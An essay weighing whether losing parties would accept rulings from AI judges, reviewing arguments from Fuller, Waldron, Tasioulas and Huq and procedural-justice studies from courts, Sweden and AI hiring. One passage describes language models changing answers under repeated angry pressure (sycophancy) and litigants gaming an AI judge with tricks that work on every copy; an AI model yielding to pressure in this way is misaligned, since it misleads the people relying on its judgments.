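If people value fair procedures only because they lead to better results, an AI judge should have little trouble winning acceptance. The builder would want to know that her evidence could affect the ruling and that the ruling was likely to be right. She might doubt both at first, but a court could give her evidence of both. An accurate AI judge that read every document might even seem fairer than an overworked human judge.

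The group-standing explanation gives more reason to doubt that people would accept losing to an AI judge. The builder can learn where she stands in her community from a human judge's respect, because the judge belongs to that community and speaks for it. An AI judge is not a fellow citizen and may have no opinion of her, so she may learn nothing about her standing from its courtesy. Sending her case to a machine could also insult her, especially if large companies still had human judges, because she might take it to mean that her dispute was not worth a person's time.

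But on this explanation, the builder could still accept losing to an AI judge. Her standing also depends on how the court as an institution treats her, and a community can use a machine without slighting anyone, as when a machine counts everyone's votes in the same way. Her acceptance would depend largely on whether she saw the AI judge as the court's way of giving her case proper attention or as a cheap substitute for that attention.

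The two explanations also suggest different ways to win her over. If she cares mainly about results, the court should publish evidence that its AI judge responds to what people tell it and gets cases right. If she cares about her standing, it may matter more that wealthy and powerful people have to take their disputes to the same judge.

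## The view that judging must be done by a human

On the third view, an AI judge's ruling lacks something that a human's would have, even if the AI reads the builder's contract correctly, lets her talk all afternoon and answers each of her points in clear prose. Many courts lean toward this view. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, the Australian appeal judge Stern (2024) observes that most jurisdictions seem strongly opposed to AI replacing judges' decisions, at least for now.

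Courts can hold a belief strongly without good reasons for it. Legal scholars and philosophers have given at least five arguments that judging must be done by a human, and an AI judge could overcome some of these objections better than others. All five are mainly about justified legitimacy, but some also imply that losers would react badly to a machine, which evidence could contradict.

### A judge who responds to argument

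One argument starts from the idea in Fuller's *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts differ from other decision-makers in letting the parties present evidence and reasoned arguments. Fuller points out that a judge at a livestock fair must also be impartial, but need not let the farmers argue for their cows. Voters take part in an election by voting, and traders take part in a contract by bargaining. A court guarantees the parties that somebody will attend to their arguments, so it is worse for a judge to sleep through them than for a voter to doze off during a political broadcast.

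An opponent of AI judges can build on Fuller's account. A decision counts as adjudication only if the parties take part through evidence and argument, and they take part only if the decision-maker can respond to their arguments as reasons. The opponent adds that a machine cannot do this, so the AI judge's decision in the builder's case is not really a judgment, however accurate it is. The argument depends on this added claim about machines.

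The claim was true of D'Amato's computer, which took in facts and returned a number, so nobody could have argued to it that a rule meant something else. A language model can take in an argument and may change its answer as a result. But responding to reasons also requires changing for good arguments and holding firm against bad ones. Suppose the builder argues that an owner who tells someone to go ahead should not be able to rely on a missing signature. A model that changes its ruling because she cites a relevant precedent is doing what Fuller wanted, but one that changes it because she makes the same point three times, more angrily each time, is giving in to pressure. Language models have sometimes done this, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

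A court could extend the test that changes a fact in the builder's statement by running the same case with a good argument, a bad argument in confident prose, and no argument. Current models would probably do well on many ordinary disputes, but it is less clear how they would do against a lawyer paid to find their weak spots. The philosopher John Tasioulas warns in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) that litigants might game an AI judge by holding back information or making irrelevant claims. Lawyers try the same things on human judges, but a trick that worked on one AI judge might work on every copy of it.

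An AI judge that passed such tests would satisfy most of what Fuller asked for. He wanted the parties to be guaranteed a chance to argue and the decision to be able to "meet the test of reason", and neither obviously requires a human judge. He also thought that courts were unsuited to some problems, which he called polycentric, however able the judge. If a court set the price of aluminium, for example, the price would affect dozens of kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and the people affected could not all be heard on every possible price. Even if a machine could calculate every effect, those people would still lack a proper chance to argue, so Fuller was more concerned with the parties' role than with the judge's mind.

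Fuller described what adjudication is and did not predict how losers would react. If his description also captures what losers care about, they should object when they learn that their arguments could not have changed the result. Students in the experiment valued a chance to speak even after the decision, which suggests that influence over the result is only part of what people want. The evidence against the prediction would be stronger if losers who knew that an AI judge had ignored their arguments accepted its rulings as readily as losers whose arguments it had answered.

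### A judge who attends to a point of view

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more concerned with respect. His *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* lists ten things that a government owes people before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on them. They include an impartial hearing, an independent and legally trained judge, a chance to confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and some right of appeal. Waldron says that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has her own view of what she did and how the rule bears on it. He thinks a legal system respects her by hearing that view.

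This is an argument against AI judges only if one adds that a being must have a point of view to attend to somebody else's. An AI judge would then be treating the builder like the dilapidated house, even when it got her case right. Waldron's own examples involve people, such as the detainees at Guantánamo Bay who wanted to answer the evidence against them before a proper court.

An AI judge could provide most of what is on Waldron's list. Independence might be the hardest item, because a government that can retrain its judge overnight has more control over it than over a human judge whom it cannot easily dismiss. This problem has little to do with humanity, but a court would need firm rules about who could change the system and when. In the added premise, "attending" could mean taking account of everything relevant that the builder says, including her own reading of the contract, which an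 accurate AI judge could do. It could also mean one person recognising another, which no improvement in accuracy or writing would supply. Waldron's examples show why it is wrong to ignore what people have to say, but not that the listener must be a person.

He accepts that letting people argue about what the law means makes the law less predictable, because a party may persuade the court to read it in a new way. A judge who is open to the builder's argument therefore cannot promise the uniformity that some supporters of AI judges, such as D'Amato, have wanted.

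Waldron thinks that when ordinary people demand the rule of law, as they did in Pakistan when an unelected administration tried to dismiss judges, they mainly want hearings and independent courts. That suggests losers would resent a quick, correct ruling from a machine that gave them no hearing. If they accepted such a ruling as readily as one that followed a hearing, he would be wrong about what they want. But the protesters in Pakistan were not choosing between human and AI judges. To test the premise about points of view, researchers would have to ask people who argued their case before an AI judge and lost whether they thought it had considered their side.

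### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a defence of human judges that would hold even if machines became better at judging. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be exposed to such decisions themselves, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be on trial too, and knowing this gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of God".

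The argument is that citizens are equals only if those who judge could be judged in turn. Nobody can send an AI to prison or sue it over a kitchen, so an AI judge would break that equality, however accurate it was and however well it wrote. The argument applies to the builder's case as well as to a criminal defendant's, since a human judge might also have a dispute with a customer or a tradesman.

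The argument from role-reversibility depends on how real the exchange of roles between judge and judged has to be. A judge with a secure salary and a large pension will probably never face eviction or apply for welfare, yet such judges decide those cases now. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be restraint, since people who have to live under the law have a reason not to apply it cruelly. The legislators and officials who controlled an AI judge would have the same reason if they had to bring their own disputes to it and could not pay for a human instead. This reply fails if the relationship between the judge and the person judged matters for its own sake.

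In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Tasioulas notes that legal rules can include mercy, such as a guideline that reduces the sentence of an offender who repents. A machine could apply that guideline. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that following a rule about leniency is not the same as showing mercy. That seems right, though an offender released a year early may not care about the difference. The builder's case leaves little room for mercy anyway, except perhaps over the $2,000 in costs.

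Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer a moral argument, which could be sound even if no loser ever considered it. It predicts reactions only if losers notice whether the judge shares their position. If they do, tenants should accept eviction more readily from a judge who rents than from one who owns several houses. If the human judge's situation made no difference to tenants, it would be hard to believe that they objected to an AI judge because it could not be evicted.

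### A judge who makes exceptions

Suppose the café owner had broken both wrists the week before and could not have signed anything. A human judge might look for a way to excuse the missing signature, because enforcing the rule would be unjust in a case that nobody had foreseen. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) call this kind of discretionary moral judgment equitable justice. They expect AI to move courts away from this and towards codified justice, which puts standard rules ahead of discretion.

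Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI judges will gradually change what people value in a legal system. AI judges are efficient and uniform, and as people get used to them, they will come to care more about efficiency and uniformity, which will make AI judges look better still. If case-by-case moral judgment is worth having, a country that adopts AI judges will gradually lose something valuable, even if every ruling follows the rules correctly. Re and Solow-Niederman also fear that people will be unable to understand how courts reach decisions, and will feel alienated from the law because they no longer have a part in it.

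There are strong reasons to want uniform decisions. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system, where applications were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent. For many of those applicants, which judge they got must have mattered more than anything they said. But Tasioulas points out that a judge who departs from a rule is not necessarily being erratic. If there was a good reason to excuse the missing signature, a judge who saw it was reasoning better than one who didn't.

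The argument was easier to make in 2019, when an AI judge was likely to be a program that scored a case on a few variables. Solove and Matsumi (2024) raise a related worry, that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted and so change the nature of the decision. A language model can read about the broken wrists in the builder's own words and write a sensible opinion on whether they excuse the missing signature. But courts could still push towards codified justice through the way they choose an AI. Accuracy is easiest to score in cases with clear answers, so a court that picks the most accurate model may get the one that sticks most closely to the rules. And if one model decided every case in the country, its way of deciding when to make an exception would replace the varied instincts of many human judges. Decisions would be more uniform, but a mistake in the model's moral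 judgment would affect everyone.

Unlike the other arguments, this one is largely a forecast, and the two changes it describes would have opposite effects. People who feel alienated from the law should become less willing to accept losing. But if the public comes to want what AI judges are good at, losers should become more willing, and perceived legitimacy could rise while justified legitimacy fell. A one-off survey could not detect either change, so researchers would have to spend years following a place that used AI judges. If people there still wanted exceptions as much as before, their values would not have shifted as Re and Solow-Niederman expect. If they felt no more alienated from the law, the fear of alienation would also look mistaken.

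### A judge who answers for the ruling

Tasioulas leaves mercy, equity and democracy aside and asks whether AI judges could serve the rule of law in a narrow sense, which includes officials deciding cases by the laws they have announced. He argues that even accurate machines, which ought to be good at that, would fall short because the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's rational autonomy, meaning their ability to step back from their wishes, weigh the reasons for acting and decide for themselves.

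Part of his case is that an AI judge might reach lawful results by correlation and write the justification afterwards. He compares such a judge to an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, and he calls the judge's justification "fool's gold". Better ways of checking what caused a ruling might remove this worry, though a well-written justification can't.

His argument about answerability would still apply if the AI judge's stated reasons were its real ones. He argues that respecting the builder's autonomy includes giving her a decision-maker who is answerable for the decision. To be answerable, a judge must have committed to following the law and to this ruling as what the law requires. A judge can make a commitment only if it can stand back and choose whether to make it. In his view, AI can't do this, so an AI judge cannot answer for its rulings as a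 human judge can, and the builder loses something valuable in itself.

Tasioulas accepts that the people who choose, design and test an AI judge can answer for it, but he thinks this is a different kind of responsibility from a human judge's. The official who bought the system answers to everybody in general for how it performs, whereas a human judge would answer to the builder for dismissing her claim. Making the AI more accurate would not remove this difference.

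His premise about what AI lacks is less secure. Tasioulas first gave the argument as a lecture in 2021, and he limits it to AI "as we currently know it" and the kinds researchers then anticipated. Current models can weigh arguments for and against a course of action and refuse to take it. Whether that amounts to commitment is disputed, and behaviour alone may not settle it. He also compares AI to the slave doctors in Plato's *Laws*, who prescribed by trial and error and explained nothing, while free doctors listened to their patients and reasoned with them. A language model that patiently explains the signature rule is closer in manner to the free doctors than to the slave doctors, which may not be true of a judge with forty cases to hear in a morning.

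Tasioulas admits that human judges often fall short of his ideals, but replies that it is at least possible for a human judge to meet them, which gives reason for hope. He also accepts that large gains in accuracy or speed could outweigh what people lose, and that the balance may differ between kinds of case. He therefore concludes that AI judges have a drawback their supporters leave out, which doesn't imply that courts should never use them.

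He comes closer than most to predicting how losers would react. He suggests that a disappointed litigant could reject the result and still value that the judge took responsibility for it. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with wanted a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. These offenders had experience of courts, but they were stating a preference and had not lost a case to an algorithm. They might also have hoped for leniency or preferred what was familiar. Researchers could test whether answerability matters by varying how answerable the human judge is. If losers accepted rulings just as readily from an anonymous human who never had to defend them, answerability would not explain why they wanted a human.

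### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) examines whether people should have a legal right to have a human decide. European data protection law already gives people a similar right, not to be subject to some important decisions that a machine makes alone. Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, in the way the state reasons about individuals, or in wider effects on society.

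Huq is particularly doubtful about the argument from dignity. Going before a human can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger hears about your failings, perhaps in public, and may take a dislike to you within minutes. Some people might feel better treated by a machine that doesn't form a personal opinion of them. Human courts also don't always explain their decisions. The US Supreme Court turns away appeals without giving reasons, and Huq notes that even Fuller did not think adjudication always required them. A defendant without legal training may find a human court as baffling as an algorithm.

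Huq also thinks that human review can do harm. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check, which was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Human review can help people in her position, but people who were rightly refused will ask for it too, those with money and education may ask most often, and the reviewer will sometimes believe the wrong person. In one study, probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its assessments less accurate overall. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

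Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* presents this more as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument than as a claim to a correct decision. The builder could complain that the AI judge was biased against small firms or handled oral evidence badly, and a successful complaint would improve the system for everyone. She could not complain merely that it had got her own case wrong, since every system makes mistakes, including criminal trials. Someone other than the AI judge would have to decide whether it was well calibrated.

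This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a human is always fairer or more careful, but a weaker one to the arguments about the builder's loss. Huq is writing about decisions that a state makes in large numbers from past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and he says this leaves out many matters that now go to trial. He also accepts that a person might fairly object to an algorithm deciding a question of moral or legal reasoning, because it would be the wrong method. He had the predictive tools of 2020 in mind. Language models have weakened that objection, but they have also moved the debate from welfare forms to contracts and witnesses, where people have more to argue about.

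Huq and Tasioulas disagree most deeply about the wish for a human judge. Huq suspects that it may be little more than an aesthetic preference, while Tasioulas takes it as a sign of something valuable. Huq acknowledges in a footnote that his examples probably cannot refute someone who insists that a state is legitimate only when people take part personally in its decisions, but he doesn't find that idea compelling.

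Researchers could check one consequence of their disagreement. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem sensible to the next generation, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time. It would count against this forecast if people who had grown up with accurate AI judges still wanted a human when they lost a case. Even if they no longer minded, Tasioulas could say that they had stopped noticing what was missing.

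## Whether fair procedure still counts for people who lose

It is hard to estimate how much losers would mind an AI judge without knowing how much they care about anything besides the result. The laboratory experiments behind the procedural view mostly involved students with little at stake, whereas the builder has lost a $40,000 claim and owes another $2,000. Researchers have also questioned people soon after real cases, including men about to go to prison. Humans decided all of these cases, so the answers suggest how much difference fair treatment can make when doubts about machines play no part.

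### What people say after real cases

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts, their opinion of these authorities, and how often they broke everyday laws. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly saw them as more legitimate. But *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions* points out that Tyler found no direct link between fair treatment and obeying the law. Fair treatment seemed to affect behaviour only through legitimacy. Many respondents had only phoned the police or been pulled over, so the survey is weaker evidence about people who lose in court.

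Casper, Tyler and Fisher (1988), in *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases*, studied people with far more to lose. They reanalysed interviews with 411 men in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix who had been charged with serious crimes and convicted. Interviewers had spoken to each man soon after his arrest and again when his case was over. About half went to jail or prison, and the median prison term was three years.

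The interviewers asked each man sixteen questions about procedure, such as whether his lawyer had listened to him and whether the judge had been honest and unbiased. Casper and colleagues then tested how well the answers predicted whether he felt fairly treated overall. They did the same for the length of his sentence and for how he thought it compared with other people's. They reported standardised coefficients, which put the predictors on a common scale where 0 means no connection. The coefficient was 0.40 for procedure, 0.21 for the comparison with other people's sentences, and 0.19 for sentence length. Among the 209 men who went to jail or prison, it was 0.45 for procedure and 0.17 for sentence length.

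It is easy to make too much of these numbers because the two measures partly overlap. A man who has just said that his judge was biased is unlikely to say that he was treated fairly overall. When interviewers asked instead whether the sentence was too heavy, the comparison with other people predicted the answer best, at 0.36, compared with only 0.23 for procedure. Casper and colleagues claim only that procedure still mattered when men stood to lose their freedom, which many lawyers had doubted. They do not conclude that it mattered more than the sentence.

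Casper and colleagues found that men who went to trial thought the procedure no fairer than men who pleaded guilty did, although a trial offers much more chance to be heard. This casts doubt on the hope that a better hearing will win losers over. Most of these trials took place before a judge alone and lasted half a day or less, so they may have given defendants little chance to be heard. But the researchers also suggest that a trial can raise a defendant's hopes, because he hears his lawyer make a serious case for acquittal before the court convicts him, as it did 89 percent of the men who stood trial. An AI judge that patiently questioned the builder all afternoon might leave her more disappointed than a brisk human judge who plainly doubted her from the start.

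The convicted men had little choice about their sentences. *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) studied people who could refuse the result. Its two studies covered individuals and companies in contract and injury cases that US federal courts had first sent to arbitration. Each side could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. The parties' opinion of how fair the procedure was predicted their choice better than the award did, whether the award was measured objectively or by what the parties thought of it. Companies, like individuals, relied heavily on the fairness of the procedure.

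Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring acceptance, because a party who declines a trial has let the award settle the matter. It also covered disputes like the builder's claim. Some people no doubt accepted an award they resented because a trial would have cost too much, but that alone would not explain why people who accepted their awards tended to think the procedure was fair.

### The corridor of a Dutch court

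In late 2015, a researcher in the Netherlands approached 827 people waiting for their hearings at a district court, and 483 agreed to fill in questionnaires before and after the hearing. Some were contesting traffic fines of €23 to €400. Others faced charges for minor crimes or were challenging official decisions, such as those on welfare benefits. The fines cases resemble the builder's, since they often came down to a driver's word against a police officer's, and most drivers had no lawyer.

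Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about the procedure, such as "My opinion was seriously listened to", and about trusting the judge. Among the 241 who knew their result and answered the relevant questions, the procedure rating by itself accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in trust. Outcome favourability accounted for about 6 percent.

Part of this large gap comes from the wording. The questions on procedure were about whether the judge was impartial and competent, and those on trust were about whether the judge was reliable. Few people would agree with one and not the other. Trusting a judge is also different from accepting the ruling, since the builder could think the judge honest and still appeal.

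Courts may not know how fair their own hearings seem to litigants. In another Dutch study, van den Bos and co-authors found that judges and litigants largely agreed about how much was at stake in a case, but differed about how fairly the judge had handled it. A court that believed its AI judge treated people well would therefore need to check with the people who had lost.

### Why a fair hearing matters more after bad news

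Psychologists have usually found that fair treatment makes more difference to people who get a bad result than to people who get a good one. They call this the process-by-outcome interaction. In a court case, it would mean that a fair hearing raises acceptance more among losers than among winners.

The ratings below are invented to show the pattern. They range from 1 (not at all willing to accept a ruling) to 7 (completely willing).

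| Invented ratings | Won the case | Lost the case |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair hearing | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Fair hearing | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Gain from a fair hearing | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In this example, a fair hearing raises acceptance by half a point for winners and two points for losers. Losing lowers acceptance by 3.5 points after an unfair hearing but only 2 after a fair one. Even so, losers who had a fair hearing are less accepting than winners who had an unfair one.

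In *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found this pattern in 45 separate samples, covering layoffs and a pay freeze as well as legal disputes. In one experiment they describe, people did clerical work for fair or unfair pay. The experimenter varied how soundly he measured their performance and how considerately he treated them, then gave them a chance to steal. They stole most when unfair pay came with unfair treatment. The experiment is useful because it measured what people did about a bad result, while most studies only ask how they feel.

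Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different reactions, so their review shows that the pattern is common but not how large it is. In the Dutch court the pattern was modest. Each extra point of fairness went with about half a point more trust when the result was favourable and about three quarters of a point more when it was unfavourable. Allowing for this difference explained only about 1 percent more of the variation in trust. The pattern was strong in the traffic cases, where the figures were 0.2 and 0.8, but the researchers did not find it in the criminal cases. They suggest that criminal defendants care so much about how the judge sees them that fair treatment matters to them whatever the result.

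The pattern most likely arises because people look for explanations of bad news. The café owner has no reason to wonder why she won, but the builder will go back over the hearing for signs that something went wrong. If she finds none, she has less to resent. Shapiro and Brett (1993) studied people whose real disputes had gone to a mediator or an arbitrator. In *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, they report that practical concerns about influencing the result helped explain how fair people thought the procedure was, except among people who had brought a grievance and won.

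Brockner and Wiesenfeld also found a few results that went the other way, mostly in studies of how people rated themselves. A plausible explanation is that people who lose before a scrupulous judge blame themselves because they can't blame the judge's bias. If an AI judge had a well-earned reputation for accuracy, the builder might accept its ruling and think less of herself for having brought the case.

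### Unfair, or just unwelcome?

People who lose may call a hearing unfair because they lost, which would explain much of this evidence more simply. If so, their reaction to the outcome partly shapes their view of the hearing, and a better hearing would do less to help losers accept the result than the surveys suggest. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued more broadly that most of the evidence is correlational. It shows that people who feel fairly treated also tend to respect and obey the law, but this could happen if, for instance, some people already have a better opinion of authority.

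The felony interviews give some support to this suspicion. Casper and colleagues found that the length of a man's sentence best predicted his view of the procedure, with a coefficient of 0.45. The police's behavior at his arrest came next, at 0.23, followed by the time he had spent talking with his lawyer, at 0.16. A long sentence probably made many men think worse of everything that led to it, although judges may instead have been ruder to the men they punished most.

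The Dutch researchers could observe this because they questioned some people challenging official decisions both before and after the written ruling arrived, which usually took about six weeks. Their average rating of the procedure fell from 5.81 to 5.45. The hearing was already over, so either the ruling or the wait must have changed their minds. The drop is only about a third of a point, but the average includes people who won, so the losers' ratings probably fell further.

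The best evidence against reverse causation also comes from the people who were still waiting for a ruling. Among them, fairness and trust were almost as closely connected (standardised coefficient 0.73) as among people who knew their result (0.77). They couldn't yet resent the ruling, although some may have guessed from the judge's questions which way it would go. Reverse causation therefore can't account for most of the connection between fairness and trust. It may account for more of the connection between fairness and acceptance, because people can only decide whether to accept a loss once they know they have lost.

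Experiments can answer the objection more directly, because chance decides who gets the fair procedure. One example is the experiment in which students spoke before or after an experimenter set their goal, though those students lost very little. *On Why Procedural Justice Matters in Court Hearings* (Hulst, van den Bos and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomised experiments with real litigants in courtrooms. The researchers tried to make some litigants less inhibited, and these litigants' opinions of the judge depended less on how fair they thought the procedure was. But the experiments varied the litigants' state of mind, not the hearing, so they cannot show what effect a fairer hearing would have had. To find that out, a court would have to give fairer hearings to some litigants at random and then follow the ones who lost.

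### Swedish schoolchildren and a party fund

The most serious challenge to the procedural view comes from 28 experiments by political scientists in Sweden on how people respond to collective decisions. In 18 of the 27 main experiments, people read about a policy, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and said which result they wanted. They then learned what the decision was and who had made it, such as local voters in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes about $290 each to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders, and varied how the decision was made.

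Everyone then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" the decision. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, with 312 adults, holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised acceptance by about 0.10. Getting the result they wanted raised it by about 0.40, or roughly 2.4 points on a seven-point scale. The last experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, used a live political issue, whether towns should be able to ban begging. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by about 0.42. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to politicians raised it by 0.02, which could easily have been chance.

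These experiments also explain why procedure seems to matter so much in the surveys. In every experiment, as in the courts, people who thought the process was fair were more accepting. But in 25 of the 27 main experiments, people also rated the process as fairer when they got the result they wanted. Because the researchers controlled both the process and the result in the stories, this is good evidence that winning or losing affects how fair a process seems. In a survey taken after a trial, some of that effect would look like an effect of the procedure.

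In the two classroom experiments most relevant to a judge, bias affected acceptance a good deal more than whether people could discuss the options. In one, an expert decided what to do with the money, and only some classes could discuss the options first. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by less than 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero. Getting the preferred result raised acceptance by 0.18. In the other, the class voted, and in some classes the experimenter openly favoured the losing side by forcing a second vote. Avoiding this bias raised acceptance by about 0.14, over half as much as getting the preferred result.

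A defender of the procedural view can reply that losing a policy decision differs from losing a lawsuit. Unlike the builder, a student who is outvoted on a party has not had her honesty questioned by an official, and nobody has treated her personally with rudeness or respect. The Swedish researchers confine their conclusion to policy decisions, and think that fair procedures may still build trust in authorities over many years. The reply has some force, because the comparison between referendums and experts concerns who holds power and offers little evidence about whether it matters to one person that a judge listened to her.

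The averages combine winners and losers, so they may also obscure the effect on losers. If about half the people in an experiment lost, and procedure didn't matter to winners, the effect on losers would be about twice the average. The effect of avoiding bias would then be about 0.27 for losers, but the effect of discussion would still be close to zero.

Losers can also be hard to convince that anyone listened. Esaiasson and co-authors combined a survey experiment with a case study of a real political decision. People gave politicians credit for listening and explaining if they believed the politicians had paid attention, but those who disliked the decision found that hard to believe. An AI judge could answer all the builder's points and still not persuade her that it had considered them, because she thinks anyone who had would have agreed with her.

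### Job seekers who could choose their procedure

People might want fair procedures only as protection against mistakes. If so, the fewer mistakes an AI judge made, the less they would care about appeals and explanations. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this idea outside the courts in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work and published their plan before examining the data.

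Each job seeker saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the system in each pair that they would rather be judged by. Several features of the systems varied at random at once, so researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice. This design is called a conjoint experiment. A system might wrongly reject 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. AI might decide alone, or a human might make the final decision. The system might also offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, or an independent check for bias.

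Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent made people about 28 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Involving a human in the decision added about 27 points, and a review after rejection added 16. An explanation and the option of a human evaluation from the start each added about 13, and the bias check added 7.

The main test was whether people valued a review more as mistakes became more common. If they want reviews to correct errors, they should value one much more when a system wrongly rejects 30 percent of good applicants than when it rejects 10 percent. But the value of a review changed by less than three points across that range, and the value of the option of a human evaluation was just as steady. The value of the bias check stayed within five points, the limit Wang and colleagues had set in advance for a negligible change. Having a human involved was worth slightly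 less at the highest error rate, though that result depended on the statistical method.

This is evidence against the idea that people want procedure only to catch mistakes. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* argues that the public uses fair procedure as a clue to whether a court has found the truth. The job seekers had less need of such clues because they knew each system's error rate, yet they still wanted the procedures. But Wang and colleagues point out that when a system made many mistakes, people may have had more need of a review but also more doubt that it would work, and these effects would cancel out. Also, even the lowest error rate was 10 percent. Someone facing a judge that erred once in a thousand cases might well care less about a right of appeal.

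These results suggest that a court could publish excellent accuracy figures for its AI judge and find that people still wanted an appeal and an explanation. The sizes of the effects carry over to courts less well. The job seekers were choosing between imaginary systems and had not just been rejected, and earlier research suggests that people judge procedures differently once they know the result. The job seekers could also apply to another employer, whereas the builder can't take her claim to a different state. A review took no time or money from applicants in the experiment, while an appeal in court would take both from the builder and the café owner.

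In the same experiment, people's willingness to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24 on a five-point scale, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. People may be willing to use a system without thinking it legitimate, so a court that counted how many people brought cases to its AI judge might overestimate how many would accept losing.

### How much an AI judge could gain

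The builder's reaction will depend on what her hearing is compared with. An impartial AI judge could make a large difference if the alternative is a judge who openly favours the café owner. The Swedish figure for avoiding bias, doubled to allow for winners who didn't care, is about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. Compared with an honest judge who gives her twenty minutes, an AI judge that listens all afternoon might add much less. The classroom experiment on discussion suggests a gain of perhaps 0.2 points, even after the same doubling.

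A clearly better hearing might raise a loser's acceptance by half a point to one point, but this is a rough guess, because it applies results about party money to a lawsuit. Individual treatment probably matters more in court, and the arbitration studies suggest that it can affect whether people keep fighting. In the first Swedish experiment, an unwelcome result lowered acceptance by about 2.4 points, so even a one-point gain would make up for less than half of the loss. The gain could still matter to a court with thousands of cases, because some losers will be almost undecided about whether to appeal.

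An AI judge would also have to achieve this gain despite being a machine. In the hiring experiment, an explanation and a bias check were together worth about 20 points, if their effects add up, while having a human involved was worth 27. The other two procedures brought a human back in. If litigants felt the same way, an AI judge working alone that explained its rulings and passed every bias check could still be less welcome than a human judge who did neither.

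## Whether a losing party can tell that a ruling was accurate

Accuracy can help the builder accept her loss only if she believes the judge is accurate. In the hiring experiment, the researchers told the job seekers how often each system made mistakes. Nobody could give the builder such a figure with the same confidence, because counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing how each case should have ended, which is usually what the parties are fighting about. In her case, no court will ever find out what the owner said in the kitchen.

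### Substitutes for an answer key

The most familiar substitute is the appeal. A judge whom higher courts rarely reverse seems to have a good record. But many losers can't afford to appeal, and appeal courts usually leave findings of fact alone, so an appeal is unlikely to correct the factual finding that the builder resents most.

Appeal judges also contradict one another. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) draws on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's top officer. A war crimes tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. Appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. In 2014, another appeal panel at the tribunal held that the law required no such proof. A reversal rate would count the trial judges as wrong, although they may well have been right under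 the 2014 ruling.

Agreement between judges is another substitute, but judges who agree may share a mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines AI models that grade other models' answers rather than court cases. Leading models from different companies tended to make the same errors, with a correlation of 0.42, about as high as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. Six leading models provided about as much independent evidence as two. If AI judges share errors in the same way, six of them could reject the builder's claim for the same bad reason.

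On other questions, models hardly agree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. When not told to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The models were giving advice, not rulings, but the results suggest that a court choosing between two AI judges might also be choosing between two attitudes to contracts.

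The answer to some legal questions depends largely on what ordinary people think. If the court had to set a reasonable price for the builder's extra work, it could compare the AI's price with what the public considers reasonable. Researchers at Duke University made this kind of comparison. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) reports that chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends.

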